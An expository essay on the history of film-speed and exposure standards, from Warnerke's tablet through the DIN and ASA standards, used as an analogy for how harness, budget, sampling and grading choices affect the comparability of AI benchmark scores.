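# Film-speed and shutter standards, and whether standard reporting conditions could make AI evaluations comparable

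## What a film speed, a stop and an AI test score measure

Film speed measures how much light a film needs to give a usable picture. A film with a higher number needs less light, so it is better suited to dim rooms and moving subjects. The first practical instrument for measuring film speed dates from 1880. For decades afterwards, photographers had to use several rival scales, some of which manufacturers inflated to make their own products look better. National standards followed, and in 1974 the American, British and German ones became a single international standard. Meanwhile, camera makers settled on shutter and aperture controls in which each step doubles or halves the light.

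AI companies publish test scores for the models they release. Most come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks measure how well a model writes software or answers science questions, and others measure whether it could help someone do serious harm. Companies run benchmarks with different software, spending limits and settings, and often do not publish which they used. One proposed solution is standard reporting conditions, which are published test settings that every company would use, or would at least report a score for. Whether these would make scores comparable depends on what goes into a score. Film speed is an older example of a number that depends on the test as well as on what is being tested.

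### Exposure, the stop and the f-number

Exposure is the light that reaches the film. It is the product of illuminance (how strongly the image from the lens lights the film, in lux) and time:

exposure = illuminance × time

Film lit at 8 lux for a hundredth of a second receives an exposure of 0.08 lux-seconds. Photographers call any doubling or halving of exposure a stop, so 0.16 lux-seconds is one stop more and 0.02 is two stops less.

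The shutter sets the exposure time, and the aperture, an adjustable opening in the lens, sets the illuminance. The aperture's size is given as an f-number, which is the focal length of the lens divided by the diameter of the opening. A 50 mm lens with an opening 25 mm wide is at f/2. Narrowing the opening to 12.5 mm gives f/4 and cuts the light to a quarter, because the light passing through depends on the opening's area, which is proportional to the square of its diameter. Multiplying the f-number by √2, or about 1.4, halves the light, which gives the series f/2, f/2.8, f/4, f/5.6, f/8, f/11, in which each step is one stop. The f-number is more useful than the diameter alone because a longer lens spreads the same light over a larger image. Two lenses of different focal lengths, both at f/8, light the film about equally.

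Film speed can also differ by a stop. On the familiar arithmetic scales, a film of speed 200 needs half the exposure of a film of speed 100. A photographer who switches to the faster film can halve the shutter time, or close the aperture from f/8 to f/11, and get a negative of about the same darkness.

This trading rests on reciprocity, the rule that half the light for twice the time has the same effect on the film. A photographer can swap 1/125 of a second at f/8 for 1/250 at f/5.6 because the product of illuminance and time stays the same. The rule holds for the exposure times of ordinary snapshots but fails outside that range. When a very dim scene needs an exposure of seconds or minutes, most films respond as though they had received less light than the product implies, so the photographer has to add time. A film speed therefore holds only for exposure times fairly close to those used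 in the test that produced it.

### The characteristic curve

Exposure alone leaves almost nothing to see on a film. The picture appears in a developing solution, which turns the crystals that light has struck into dark metallic silver. Density, the usual measure of this darkness, is the logarithm of how strongly the film blocks light. At a density of 1 the film lets through a tenth of the light, and at a density of 2 a hundredth.

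In 1890 Ferdinand Hurter and Vero Driffield, working in England, published a way of measuring photographic plates that led to the graph now called the characteristic curve. It plots the density of the developed film against the logarithm of exposure. For most films the curve looks like a slanted S. It has a flat "toe" at the lower left, where the film has received too little light to show much, then a fairly straight climb whose slope is a measure of contrast, and a "shoulder" at the top, where more light darkens the film only slightly. Because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, a stop has the same width, about 0.3, anywhere along it.

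To get a film speed from the curve, one picks a point on it and divides a constant by the exposure at that point. National standards later specified the point and the constant. The curve itself depends on how the film is developed. If two strips from the same roll receive identical exposures but one is developed for longer, that strip comes out denser, especially where it received a lot of light, so its curve is steeper. It also reaches any given density at a lower exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed point is a certain faint density, which a strip developed for six minutes reaches at 0.008 lux-seconds and a strip developed for twelve minutes reaches at 0.005. With a constant of 0.8, the first strip has a speed of 100 and the second a speed of 160, and the maker could print either number on the box. A warmer solution, a different recipe or more stirring would also change the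 result, so a film speed is meaningful only if the maker states how the film was processed.

Even when the processing is fixed, a film's measured speed depends on which point of the curve is used. By 1939 researchers had proposed five rules for choosing that point. One uses the exposure that leaves the faintest visible darkening. Hurter and Driffield's rule extends the straight part of the curve downwards until it meets the density of unexposed film, and uses the exposure at the crossing. A film with a long, gentle toe does well under the faintest-darkening rule and can do badly under Hurter and Driffield's, so switching rules can reverse the ranking of two films even if the films and the developing solution stay the same.

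### One AI task from prompt to score

Terminal-Bench tests how well an AI model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. One task in version 2.0, bn-fit-modify, involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which quantities depend on which. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, describes a task as a folder with three main parts: a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off virtual computer) and a test script.

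A run starts when Harbor, the software that the Terminal-Bench team built to run such tests, sets up the container and passes the instruction to a harness. A language model only produces text, and the harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that turns this text into actions. It gives the model tools, carries out the commands the model writes, feeds the results back, manages the model's memory of the run and determines when the run stops. Harnesses differ a good deal. According to Harbor's documentation, its reference harness, Terminus-2, offers the model a single tool, a live terminal session, and by default starts to summarise the history when the model has room for fewer than 8,000 more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, come with their own tools and prompts. Each Terminal-Bench score therefore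 applies to a particular combination of model and harness.

The model writes its commands one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the sampling parameters control how the software picks among them. The best known parameter is temperature. At 0 the software takes the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. Terminus-2 uses 0.7 by default. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a coding benchmark and found that scores varied from run to run even at a temperature of 0.

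Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how a model's first few commands can decide its result on the task bn-fit-modify. Some models begin by installing a standard set of Python packages for data science. This works if the container has plenty of memory. If memory is tight, the container runs out during the installation and the attempt ends before the model has written any of the solution. Other models implement the mathematics from scratch using only what Python already includes, which needs far less memory. The available memory therefore helps determine which models pass, and a reader can't tell this from the score alone.

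A test also has a budget, which is the tokens, time, money or number of attempts that a model may use. Terminal-Bench's *Tasks* describes an older format that gave the model 180 seconds per task unless the task's author set another limit. Other software may not apply such limits. Meridian Labs' *Task Format*, a guide to running Harbor tasks in a different program, notes that the program ignores the time limit on the model's work. Two testers could therefore run what they both believe is the same task, one with a time limit and one without.

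When the model stops, a grader scores its work. For most coding tasks, the grader is a script that checks the final state of the container. Graders can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions Terminal-Bench tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location, so a model could write a correct script and still fail. Some tasks use a second AI model as the judge, and a different judge may give a different score.

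One attempt at a task gives a pass or a fail. Since results vary between attempts, testers usually run several and must choose how to combine them. A model that succeeds on a task three times in four has an average score of 75%. If it gets three tries and needs only one success, its expected score is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If all three tries must succeed, its expected score is 0.75³, or about 42%.

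The last setting is the version of the benchmark. Maintainers repair faulty tasks and drop easy ones, so scores from two versions may come from different tests. Terminal-Bench's instructions for a run put much of this information into one command, which names the version (4.1.0), the harness (Claude Code), the model (Claude Sonnet 5), the number of attempts (five) and the company whose computers host the containers. The command doesn't specify how much reasoning the model should do before it acts, so Harbor leaves that to the harness's default, which a reader would have to look up separately.

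These settings affect scores more on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* examined GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions that needs no tools. Four public programs for running it used four different prompt wordings and temperatures from 0 to 1. Epoch AI varied both settings with one OpenAI model and found no statistically significant difference in the scores. But on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, changing only the harness changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11%.

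Many of these choices involve elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, retries or extra training. A tester can run every model under a standard condition, with one published set of settings, or under a best-effort condition, with settings tuned to get the most from each model. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out how far the best systems can go. It warns that tuning a harness to each model makes direct comparison difficult and risks fitting the harness to the test. However, a model may do worse in a standard harness than it could in another.

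### Disclosing conditions, fixing them and agreeing what the number is for

People who publish numbers like these can do three things about the conditions behind them, and it is easy to take one for another.

Film manufacturers and AI companies can disclose their test conditions. A film manufacturer would print the developing solution, temperature and development time next to the speed, and an AI company would list its harness, budget and other conditions. Disclosure lets readers see that two numbers came from different tests, but it does not make the numbers comparable. For example, the Terminal-Bench table in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives the harness and reasoning effort for every model. Claude models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's models ran in Codex, so readers can see that the harnesses differ but cannot compare the models alone. The stated setting is also not always the one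 that ran. Epoch AI found that when it reached an open OpenAI model through one chain of intermediaries, the instruction about reasoning effort was not passed on, and the low, medium and high settings all performed alike.

They can also fix the conditions, so that everybody develops film in the same way or runs models in the same harness with the same memory and time. A company can use one setup for all its own models without disclosing it, and compare those models with each other, but outsiders cannot compare them with any others. Fixed conditions may also be unfair. A tight memory limit favours models that write lean code, and a generous one favours models that use resource-heavy tools. Anthropic considers both legitimate to test.

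People have to agree what the number is for before they can choose between two such limits. An astronomer photographing faint stars needs to know the least light that leaves any trace on a plate, while a portrait photographer needs to know the least that gives a good print. Both could develop the same film identically, disclose everything and still need different numbers. The ways of counting attempts raise the same problem. Anthropic points out that one success in several tries is enough for some tools, while customers who rely on an AI agent expect it to work every time. The model in the example above scores 98% for the first purpose and 42% for the second.

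Photographers and film manufacturers combined these remedies in different ways at different times, and AI testers are doing so now. Each case below shows whether people disclosed the conditions, fixed them, or agreed on what readers should learn from the number.

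## Plate and film speeds before national standards, 1880 to 1934

Until the 1870s photographers had little use for speed numbers. Most used wet collodion plates, which they exposed while still wet and which all had about the same speed. Then several firms began to sell ready-made dry plates, sheets of glass coated with silver bromide in gelatine. Their speeds varied a great deal, so a photographer opening a new box could not tell how long to expose the plates.

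Manufacturers at first marked boxes of plates "x times", meaning x times as fast as wet collodion. A plate marked "10 times" should have needed a tenth of the exposure. But manufacturers had no agreed light source or developing solution for the comparison. Collodion plates also varied too much to serve as a unit, and for this reason Alfred Hitchins dismissed the numbers as meaningless in *Maintaining Photographic Standards* (1917). Hitchins ran the research laboratory of Ansco, an American film manufacturer, and described most of the tests that followed.

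### Warnerke's tablet

Leon Warnerke, a Polish engineer who had settled in London, built the first practical instrument for testing plates in 1880. It had a screen with 25 numbered squares, each with more pigment than the one before, so that each let through less light. The tester laid the screen over the plate, burned a strip of magnesium next to a tablet of luminous paint, and then held the glowing tablet over the screen for a set time. The highest number visible on the developed plate gave its speed. If that number was 20, the plate had a speed of 20 degrees Warnerke, while a slower plate might show nothing beyond 15.

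Testers soon had trouble with almost every part of this. Hitchins reports that no two of the numbered screens agreed, so square 20 on one instrument might let through as much light as square 18 or 22 on another. The paint's glow began to fade as soon as the magnesium went out, so a tester who was slow to put the tablet in place gave the plate less light. The pigment also absorbed some colours more than others. Even the number of squares varied. The example in the Science Museum Group's *Warnerke's Standard Sensitometer*, No. 79, has 21 squares and takes an exposure of 30 seconds.

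Some manufacturers went on using the scale long after its faults were known. In 1917 American photographers could still buy plates called Seed 23 and Seed 27, after the last square that each was supposed to show. Accounts differ on how much faster the 27 was. According to Hitchins, each square let through a third less light than the one before, which would make the 27 about five times as fast as the 23. In other accounts the light halved every three squares, which would make the 27 about two and a half times as fast.

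### Hurter and Driffield's inertia

Hurter was a chemist and Driffield an engineer at the same alkali works in Widnes, in north-west England, and photography was their hobby. In their 1890 paper, which the Royal Photographic Society reprinted in *The Photographic Researches of Ferdinand Hurter and Vero C. Driffield* (1920), they raised a further objection to Warnerke's test. The last visible number depended on how the tester developed the plate, and they could mix a developer that made a fast plate give a thoroughly misleading result. They wanted a number that did not depend on development or anyone's eyesight.

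Their light source was a standard candle, shielded from draughts and placed one metre from the plate. One second of this light is a candle-metre-second, roughly a lux-second. They exposed eight parts of the plate to between 2.5 and 320 candle-metre-seconds, doubling the exposure each time, and left one strip unexposed. They developed the plate in a ferrous oxalate solution until it had a clear deposit, rather than for a fixed time. Then they measured the density of each patch and subtracted the density of the unexposed strip to correct for fog, the silver that darkens without any light.

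Along the straight middle part of the characteristic curve, the densities fit a simple equation:

D = γ (log E − log i)

Here D is density, E is exposure and γ is the slope of the line. The last term, i, is the exposure at which the extended line meets zero density, which Hurter and Driffield called the inertia. A fast plate has a low inertia, so they defined speed as 34/i. The 34 had no physical meaning and was chosen to suit the actinograph, an exposure slide rule that they had designed and were selling.

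One of their test plates, the Manchester Slow, had a density of 0.46 after 20 candle-metre-seconds and 1.27 after 160. A line through those two points reaches zero density at about 6.1 candle-metre-seconds, the plate's inertia, which gives a speed of 5.6. A second plate of the same make had an inertia of 5.9, giving a speed of 5.8. Three Ilford plates, the Ordinary, Rapid and Special Rapid, had speeds of 17, 24 and 60.

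The method rests on Hurter and Driffield's finding that longer development raised all of a plate's densities by nearly the same factor. When they tripled the development time of one Ilford plate from 4 to 12 minutes, the densities of the four patches they measured rose by factors between 1.60 and 1.66. Multiplying every density by the same number makes the line steeper but does not move the point where it meets zero. They also cut a plate into four pieces, developed two in hydroquinone and two in eikonogen for different times, and got practically the same inertia from all four. If this held in general, two laboratories could use different developing solutions and still agree on a plate's speed.

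It held only under certain conditions. Many photographers added potassium bromide to the developer to hold back fog, and some emulsions already contained it. In *Sensitometry of Photographic Emulsions and a Survey of the Characteristics of Plates* (1922), Davis and Walters reported work at the US Bureau of Standards showing that, with bromide present, the inertia falls as development continues. In an example from Hitchins, a plate had a speed of 68 after one development time and 113 after twice that time, and he calculated its true speed as 157. Hurter and Driffield saw almost no effect when they varied the bromide in 1890, but they tripled the development time along with the bromide, and the longer time may have cancelled out the effect of the extra bromide.

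The candle's colour was also a problem. Its orange-red light mattered little for the plates of 1890, which responded mainly to blue. But manufacturers later added dyes that made plates sensitive to yellow or red, and Hitchins warned that by candlelight these would seem five or six times as fast as they really were. He used an acetylene flame behind a blue-violet filter instead. Davis and Walters used a car headlamp bulb behind blue glass, chosen so that the light matched the colour of average noon sunlight in Washington.

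Researchers also disagreed about how to measure density. Two months after the 1890 paper came out, Captain William Abney, another photographic researcher, objected that because a negative scatters light, readings on Hurter and Driffield's instrument depended on the distance between the negative and the screen inside. He measured one negative at several distances, and it seemed to let through 1/154 of the light at the shortest and 1/77 at the longest. His own method gave about 1/40. As densities, these are 2.2, 1.9 and 1.6. Hurter and Driffield replied, and the argument continued into 1891.

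As a result, "H&D speed" came to mean several things. The Bureau of Standards kept the inertia but defined speed as 10/i, so a plate with an inertia of 0.036 had a speed of about 275 on the Bureau's scale and about 940 on the original one. A revision in 1925 changed the light source, and another in 1928 changed the developing solution and the constant. Even so, Rawling (1943) judged in *Sensitometry Since Hurter and Driffield* that the principle of such testing was still as the two men had left it, and that only the details had changed.

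### Scheiner's degrees and the Eder-Hecht wedge

In Germany and much of the rest of Europe, photographers more often used a scale from astronomy. Julius Scheiner, a German astronomer, wanted to compare plates for photographing the sky, and in 1894 he rated them by the least exposure that left a visible darkening after development. Speed measured this way is called threshold speed. As Davis and Walters describe such tests, the tester gives the plate a graded series of exposures, through a set of known densities or behind a rotating wheel with openings of different widths, and then looks for the faintest visible patch.

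Scheiner's scale originally ran from 1 to 20 degrees, and a plate at 20 was a hundred times as fast as a plate at 1. There are 19 steps between them, all multiplying the speed by the same factor, so each step is the nineteenth root of 100:

100^(1/19) ≈ 1.27

An increase of three degrees multiplied the speed by about 2.07. A plate of 13 degrees therefore needed about half the exposure of a plate of 10 degrees, and photographers could treat three degrees as one stop.

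A threshold test suits astronomers better than portrait photographers. Davis and Walters objected that observers disagree about what is just visible, and that such a faint density adds nothing to a print. A plate that develops quickly also seems faster than one that develops slowly, even if the slow-developing plate would need less exposure once both had reached the same contrast. Their main objection concerned plates whose characteristic curve has a long toe. They compared two plates that a threshold test would rate as practically equal, but whose speeds based on inertia were 380 and 170 on the Bureau's scale.

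Around 1920 the Austrian scientist Josef Maria Eder and his colleague Walter Hecht introduced a simpler instrument. It had a wedge, a strip of grey that darkened smoothly from one end to the other, instead of separate squares. The tester exposed the plate through the wedge and read off how far along it the image reached, in Eder-Hecht grades. The grey was neutral, absorbing all colours about equally, which corrected one of the faults of Warnerke's pigment. But the tester still had to decide where a fading image ended, and longer development could move that point.

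### Scheiner inflation

European manufacturers kept Scheiner's name on their boxes but gradually gave up his procedure. The German standards committee wrote in its introduction to the national standard of January 1934 that Scheiner's method had not fully met the needs of practical photography, even after Eder modified it. Each manufacturer therefore worked out its Scheiner degrees by its own system, often by crude comparison with another manufacturer's plates. The committee concluded that the degrees on the boxes no longer had anything to do with Scheiner's test and had become inflated.

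Manufacturers could push speed numbers up without falsifying any measurement if they rated their plates against rivals' plates instead of making Scheiner's measurement. Suppose a manufacturer finds that its new plate matches a rival's plate marked 20 degrees, and prints 21 on the box because the rival's number is probably generous too. The rival tests its next plate against that one and prints 22. After three such increases, a plate of unchanged speed carries a number three degrees higher, and the buyer thinks it is twice as fast.

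Photographers were also slow to notice exaggerated speeds, because a one-degree exaggeration cuts the exposure by about a fifth, and most negatives can tolerate that. In the late 1930s, the film manufacturer Agfa published an article in its *Motion Picture Topics* arguing that exposures could vary by as much as 3 to 1 and still give negatives that were hard to tell apart. This tolerance protected photographers from small exaggerations, but also let manufacturers exaggerate a little without much risk.

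The same Scheiner number could mean different speeds in America and Europe. A later conversion table, *Comparison of Emulsion-Speed Values*, lists American and European Scheiner degrees in separate columns, which differ by six degrees in every row. A film with an H&D speed of 2,000 is at 28 degrees in the American column and 34 in the European. Since the H&D speed in the table doubles every three degrees, six degrees is a fourfold difference in speed. A photographer who took the 34 from a European box and looked it up in an American exposure guide would give the film a quarter of the light it needed, or two stops too little.

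The table comes with a warning that it is only a rough guide, because the systems behind it differ in their premises, methods and test conditions. A change of speed point can reverse the ranking of two films, so no single factor could convert both films' speeds correctly. *L'Indication numérique de la sensibilité des plaques*, published in the French review Photos in the autumn of 1931, called the question of how to put speed numbers on plates far from resolved.

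### The Dresden congress of 1931

By then the Germans had been working on a standard for over a year. At the first meeting of the German Society for Photographic Research, in May 1930, several speakers said a standard would have to fix the light source, how the exposures were graded, the development, and how the result was turned into a number. In the discussion, members stressed that the number had to be simple, unambiguous and good enough for practical photographers, but did not yet have to be scientifically exhaustive.

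The Eighth International Congress of Photography met in Dresden from 3 to 8 August 1931. The chemist Samuel Edward Sheppard reported on it in the *Résumé of the Proceedings of the Dresden International Photographic Congress* (1932). An American committee had proposed a standard lamp and daylight filter in Paris in 1925, and the British had accepted them in 1928. At Dresden the other national committees accepted them too, but the delegates did not agree on how to expose, develop or measure the plate, or how to express the result.

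The German standards committee had a proposal for each of these. Testers would expose the plate through a stepped wedge for a twentieth of a second, using a drop shutter. They would develop it in a tray with a brush, in a prescribed solution of metol and hydroquinone, and continue to what the committee called "optimal" development. They would measure density in diffuse light, with the details to follow. This would set a common rule on a matter Abney had raised forty years earlier. They would calculate the speed from the amount of light that produced a density of 0.1 above fog. The Germans said that uncontrolled speed numbers on photographic goods had forced them to act, and people at the congress called the situation "Scheiner inflation".

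The American and British delegations thought it too early to apply such standards to industry. They also objected to the wedge and to the choice of speed point. Sheppard's report compares the German speed point to a very rough measure of the exposure at which the curve reaches a minimum slope. It adds that even the minimum-slope measure would not suit some uses of some materials.

The objection to the wedge probably reflects a disagreement about reciprocity. A wedge gives every patch the same exposure time and varies the brightness. The sector wheel that Hurter and Driffield had adopted in 1891 keeps the brightness constant and varies the time. According to the Cinematographic Annual (1930), it had nine openings, each half as wide as the last. Since reciprocity does not hold exactly, the two methods can give different speeds. Davis and Walters had defended the wheel in 1922, arguing that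 speeds measured at one fixed time apply only to that time, and that an accurate instrument that varied the brightness would be very complicated. The German side could answer that a camera works like the wedge, because every part of a picture is exposed for the same time and only the brightness differs.

The Americans and British were right that a single number could not describe a plate for every purpose. But the Germans also had a reasonable case, because the numbers already on the boxes had no definite meaning and would have stayed in use until a better measure was found. According to Sheppard, the Germans were to send a revised version of their standard to the other national committees, which would have six months to respond. If they approved, a small international committee would spend another six months working out rules for commercial use. At least one later history says instead that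 the congress approved the German standard. Germany went ahead with a national standard in January 1934.

### The exposure-meter firms test film themselves

In the United States, the pressure for accurate film speeds came from companies that made exposure meters. In August 1932 the Weston Electrical Instrument Corporation introduced its model 617, one of the first meters to measure light with a photoelectric cell. Converting a meter's reading into a shutter time and an aperture requires a film speed. If the speed printed on the box was too high, the meter would indicate too little exposure, and the customer might well blame the meter.

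Weston therefore published its own film speeds, using a system its engineer William Nelson Goodwin had devised. Goodwin took the speed from a point well up the characteristic curve, where densities are closer to those of a normal negative, so a long toe helped a film much less than it did in a threshold test. His speeds were lower than those film manufacturers liked to advertise. According to the notes to the conversion table, Weston's rules also required film bought on the open market and stored for three months at about 20°C and 55% humidity. A manufacturer could test film fresh from the factory, but Weston's samples were closer to what a customer would load into a camera. The age of the samples mattered because, as Hitchins had found, plates develop more slowly as they get older.

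The Bureau of Standards was well placed to do the same in 1920. Davis and Walters tested some 90 American brands that year and complained that some brand names were misleading and some manufacturers sold practically identical plates under different names. But they published their results without naming any plate or manufacturer. Batches of the same brand commonly differed in speed by 5 to 25%, so a fair list would have needed averages over many batches and regular updates, which the Bureau could not provide. Weston could, because its lists helped to sell its meters. It tested most of the films of the time and issued the lists as booklets.

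Once photographers trusted Weston numbers, other people began to use them without permission. Weston warned readers about this in its booklets. In the 1946 edition, it told them not to rely on Weston speeds from any other source unless a notice said the speeds were official and printed by agreement with the company. Scheiner, by contrast, had no company to object when manufacturers put his name on numbers that did not come from his test.

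General Electric, which also made meters, started its own list of film values in about 1937. A few rows of the conversion table show how many numbers a single film could have by then:

| H&D | Weston | General Electric | American Scheiner | European Scheiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 30 | 22° | 28° |
| 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 25° | 31° |
| 2,000 | 80 | 120 | 28° | 34° |

Not every film manufacturer believed that better numbers would help. The Agfa article held that existing speed numbers had very limited value because nobody had established what a correctly exposed negative was, and because differences in subject and lighting mattered far more than differences between films. Agfa had an interest in saying so, since independent lists tended to lower the industry's numbers. But it was right that correct exposure had no agreed definition. Weston and General Electric had both tested film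 independently, yet in these rows General Electric's values are one and a half times Weston's. A photographer who set a Weston number on a General Electric meter would overexpose the film by a little more than half a stop.

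## The German, American and international film-speed standards

Germany's national standard, DIN 4512, kept the speed point at a density of 0.1 above fog, as the German committee had proposed at Dresden. A patch of that density blocks only about a fifth of the light, but an instrument can measure it, so testers no longer had to agree on what was just visible.

The committee also slightly adjusted the size of Scheiner's steps. A DIN speed was ten times the base-10 logarithm of the film's relative speed, and manufacturers at first printed it as a fraction, such as 18/10° DIN. An increase of one degree multiplied the speed by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. Three degrees multiplied it by 1.995, which is closer to an exact doubling than the 2.07 of Scheiner's scale. Photographers could still treat three degrees as one stop, as they had with Scheiner's scale.

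The weak part of the test was the development procedure. Testers were to develop the film to what the committee called the optimum, and longer development lets a film reach a density of 0.1 at a lower exposure. A film could therefore get a higher speed number in the test than its performance in a customer's darkroom would justify. Critics called the procedure unrealistic because no amateur would develop film that way. A density of 0.1 also had no fixed relation to a good picture. If two films reached it at the same exposure, the one with the longer, flatter toe could still lose shadow detail.

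Even so, the German speed point was simple enough for other countries to adopt. In 1941, while at war with Germany, Britain used it in its own standard, BS 935, along with logarithmic speed numbers.

### Loyd Jones's print experiments

Loyd Jones, chief physicist at Kodak's research laboratory from 1916 to 1954, also chaired Z38, the photographic committee of the American Standards Association (ASA). In *L. A. Jones and His Work on Photographic Sensitometry*, C. E. Kenneth Mees (1954) recalled that Jones felt the need for an agreed standard and came to believe that speed should depend on the exposure needed for prints of the best possible quality. Because no instrument measures print quality, Jones had to ask people to judge it.

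Jones reported the main experiments in 1939 in *The Evaluation of Negative Film Speeds in Terms of Print Quality*. A thread on the photography forum Photrio, *speed point, 0.1 over base plus fog or 1/3 of gamma?*, quotes the paper at length. He wanted to photograph the same scene many times on several films, changing only the exposure. Outdoor light would not stay constant long enough, and he found it practically impossible for a living model to hold a pose through a whole series or resume it another day. So he appears to have used photographs in place of a live scene. His group made transparencies from original negatives and copied them with a camera at a range of exposures, which gave each film the same unchanging scene.

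The group then made prints from each series of negatives and showed them to 200 observers. The observers picked two prints in each series, the first that was just acceptable and the first that was excellent. They were told to choose the print that came closest to how they imagined the original scene had looked. A second Photrio thread, *0.6 -- standard contrast?*, reproduces the results for four films, labelled A to D.

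Print quality rose steeply with exposure at first and then levelled off. Beyond that point the observers disagreed about whether more exposure made the prints slightly better or slightly worse, but Jones had no doubt about the curve's general shape. He defined speed by the exposure at which the curve levelled off, the least that would give a negative "from which an excellent print can be made".

Jones could then check the older rules against the exposures the observers had chosen. Hurter and Driffield's inertia matched these poorly, because the distance between the inertia point and the chosen exposure varied a good deal with the shape of the characteristic curve. Film D, which had a long toe, needed more exposure than the others for its first excellent print. Jones also rejected the German rule, which used a low fixed density, and wrote that he could find no justification for it in the theory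 of how photographs reproduce tones.

The slope of the curve worked better. Shadow detail depends on small differences in density between neighbouring tones, and where the toe is nearly flat, those differences are too small to print. Jones had earlier considered a fixed minimum slope as the speed point, but the print judgements suggested that the slope in the shadows had to be a certain fraction of the negative's average slope. This makes sense because a printer can choose a more contrasty paper for a soft negative, which steepens the shadows and the rest of the picture together, but can't easily rescue shadows that are too flat compared with everything else.

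Photographers still argue about how far to trust these judgements. One contributor to the first thread asks what would have happened if Jones had given the observers different instructions, since many photographers don't want an accurate record of the scene. Another suspects that the general public's taste in prints differs from his own. Both doubts are reasonable when deciding how to expose a particular picture, but Jones wanted the average opinion of the photographic public, and the speed printed on a film box has to suit buyers in general.

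A retired Kodak employee in the second thread, who had helped to run similar print tests, says that the consistently better prints came from negatives with more exposure than the one that gave the first excellent print. That fits Jones's curve. The first excellent print marks the lower limit of good exposure, so a photographer who aims for exactly that exposure will sometimes underexpose.

### The American standard of 1943

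Jones's committee published a proposed method in February 1941 for about a year of trial and criticism, according to *ASA Committee Proposes Method for Determining Speed of Film* (1941). The ASA adopted it in 1943 as Z38.2.1 and revised it in 1946 and 1947. In the 1950s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) turned the 1947 version into an international recommendation, *Method for Determining Photographic Speed and Exposure Index* (1955), which sets out the full procedure.

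The tester plots the film's characteristic curve and marks off a stretch of the horizontal axis 1.5 log units wide, which is a factor of about 32 in exposure. The width comes from an ordinary scene. Its brightest part is about 128 times as bright as its darkest, but in a typical amateur camera of the time the ratio at the film was only about 32. The tester slides this stretch along from the left until the slope of the curve at its lower end is 0.3 of the average slope over the whole stretch. The exposure at the lower end, E, gives the speed:

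speed = 1/E

The speed point became known as the fractional gradient because the rule uses a fraction of the average slope. If the average slope is 0.60 and the curve first reaches a slope of 0.18 at 0.005 lux-seconds, the film has a speed of 200.

Photographers set their meters to the committee's second number, the exposure index, which was the speed divided by four. This film, with a speed of 200, had an index of 50. ISO told manufacturers to write the speed with a zero in front, as 0200, so that nobody would confuse the two.

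Dividing by four made the index agree with the numbers already in use on exposure meters. It also left a margin for errors in lighting, processing and camera operation. A photographer who followed the index gave the film about two and a half times the exposure needed for an excellent print.

The committee was less strict about development than about the speed point. Roll film went into a prescribed solution for four minutes, or for up to eight if its average slope had not yet reached 0.50. Film for miniature cameras went into a different solution for 8 to 20 minutes. Sheet film had to be developed to an average slope between 0.60 and 0.80. These times were much closer than the German optimum to what customers did, but two films could still be tested at different contrasts.

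The recommendation also settled one of the disputes from Dresden. The Americans and British had objected at Dresden to the German wedge, which varies the brightness of the light and keeps the exposure time the same. The American method now required an instrument of that type, with an exposure time between 1/20 and 1/80 of a second.

### Why manufacturers took up the American numbers

The ASA could publish a method but could not make manufacturers print the result. The reasons for its success must be inferred from dates and the details of the method, which suggest that several groups contributed.

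Jones's committee supplied the measurement and had an answer to Agfa's complaint that nobody had established what a correctly exposed negative was. Its chairman worked for Kodak, which was well placed to use the new numbers on its own film. Canon Collector's *ASA, Din, ISO, and EV*, a hobbyist's page, says that Kodak's influence in the market made the ASA scale a world standard. This is plausible, but the page gives no evidence.

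*ISO Speed Standard for Film Speed*, a short history by ANSI, the ASA's successor, says the ratings of the exposure-meter firms Weston and General Electric motivated the ASA to develop its own. The details of the standard support this. The committee scaled its index to suit existing meters, and its numbers fell between those of the two companies. A film at 80 on Weston's scale was about 100 on the ASA's and 120 on General Electric's. Neither company's customers had to relearn exposure. The committee also stored film for three months before testing it, as Weston did. But Weston bought its samples in shops, while the committee took them from the manufacturer's plant, or from an accredited distributor if the plant could not supply them. Film manufacturers probably found that easier to accept.

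The war came too late to explain the standard itself. The committee published its proposal ten months before the United States entered the war, and the ASA's separate war committee on photography did not start work until December 1943, according to *War Standards for Photographic Equipment Speed Military Instruction*.

But the armed forces did help to spread the numbers. They had been buying ordinary commercial meters, some of which failed in the field. Whittenton (1944), in *Report of Subcommittee G on Exposure Meters*, described a proposed military specification that would require ASA index numbers on every meter. One of its main purposes was to make meters from different companies indicate more nearly the same exposure. All of them were to follow one equation:

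T = 1.25 × f² / (B × S)

T is the shutter time in seconds, f the f-number, B the brightness of the subject in candles per square foot and S the exposure index. With a subject brightness of 320, an exposure index of 100 and a lens at f/16, the time is 320/32,000, or a hundredth of a second. If two companies use different values of S for the same film, their meters will give different shutter times, however well they are made. Three leading meter manufacturers contributed test data to the specification, so they were already working with the ASA number before the war ended.

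General Electric switched its meters to the ASA scale in February 1946. Weston introduced its first meter with the ASA scale in 1949 and kept selling others with its own scale until about 1955. The meter firms probably adopted the ASA scale mainly because the committee had produced a number they could use at little cost. Wartime buying gave them a further reason, but if military orders had been decisive, Weston would probably have switched sooner. Once the meters carried ASA numbers, film manufacturers had good reason to print them on their boxes.

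### A fixed density at a fixed contrast

Other countries followed only in part. Britain gave up the German speed point in 1947 and adopted the fractional gradient in a new standard, BS 1380. In April 1948 the ASA, which ran the secretariat of ISO's photography committee, proposed its own standard as an international draft. None of the committee's members commented, and the secretariat took this as agreement. When ISO asked its 29 member countries to approve the draft in 1951, 15 did, but Germany did not. ISO accepted the method as a recommendation in 1954, but only the national standard remained valid in each country.

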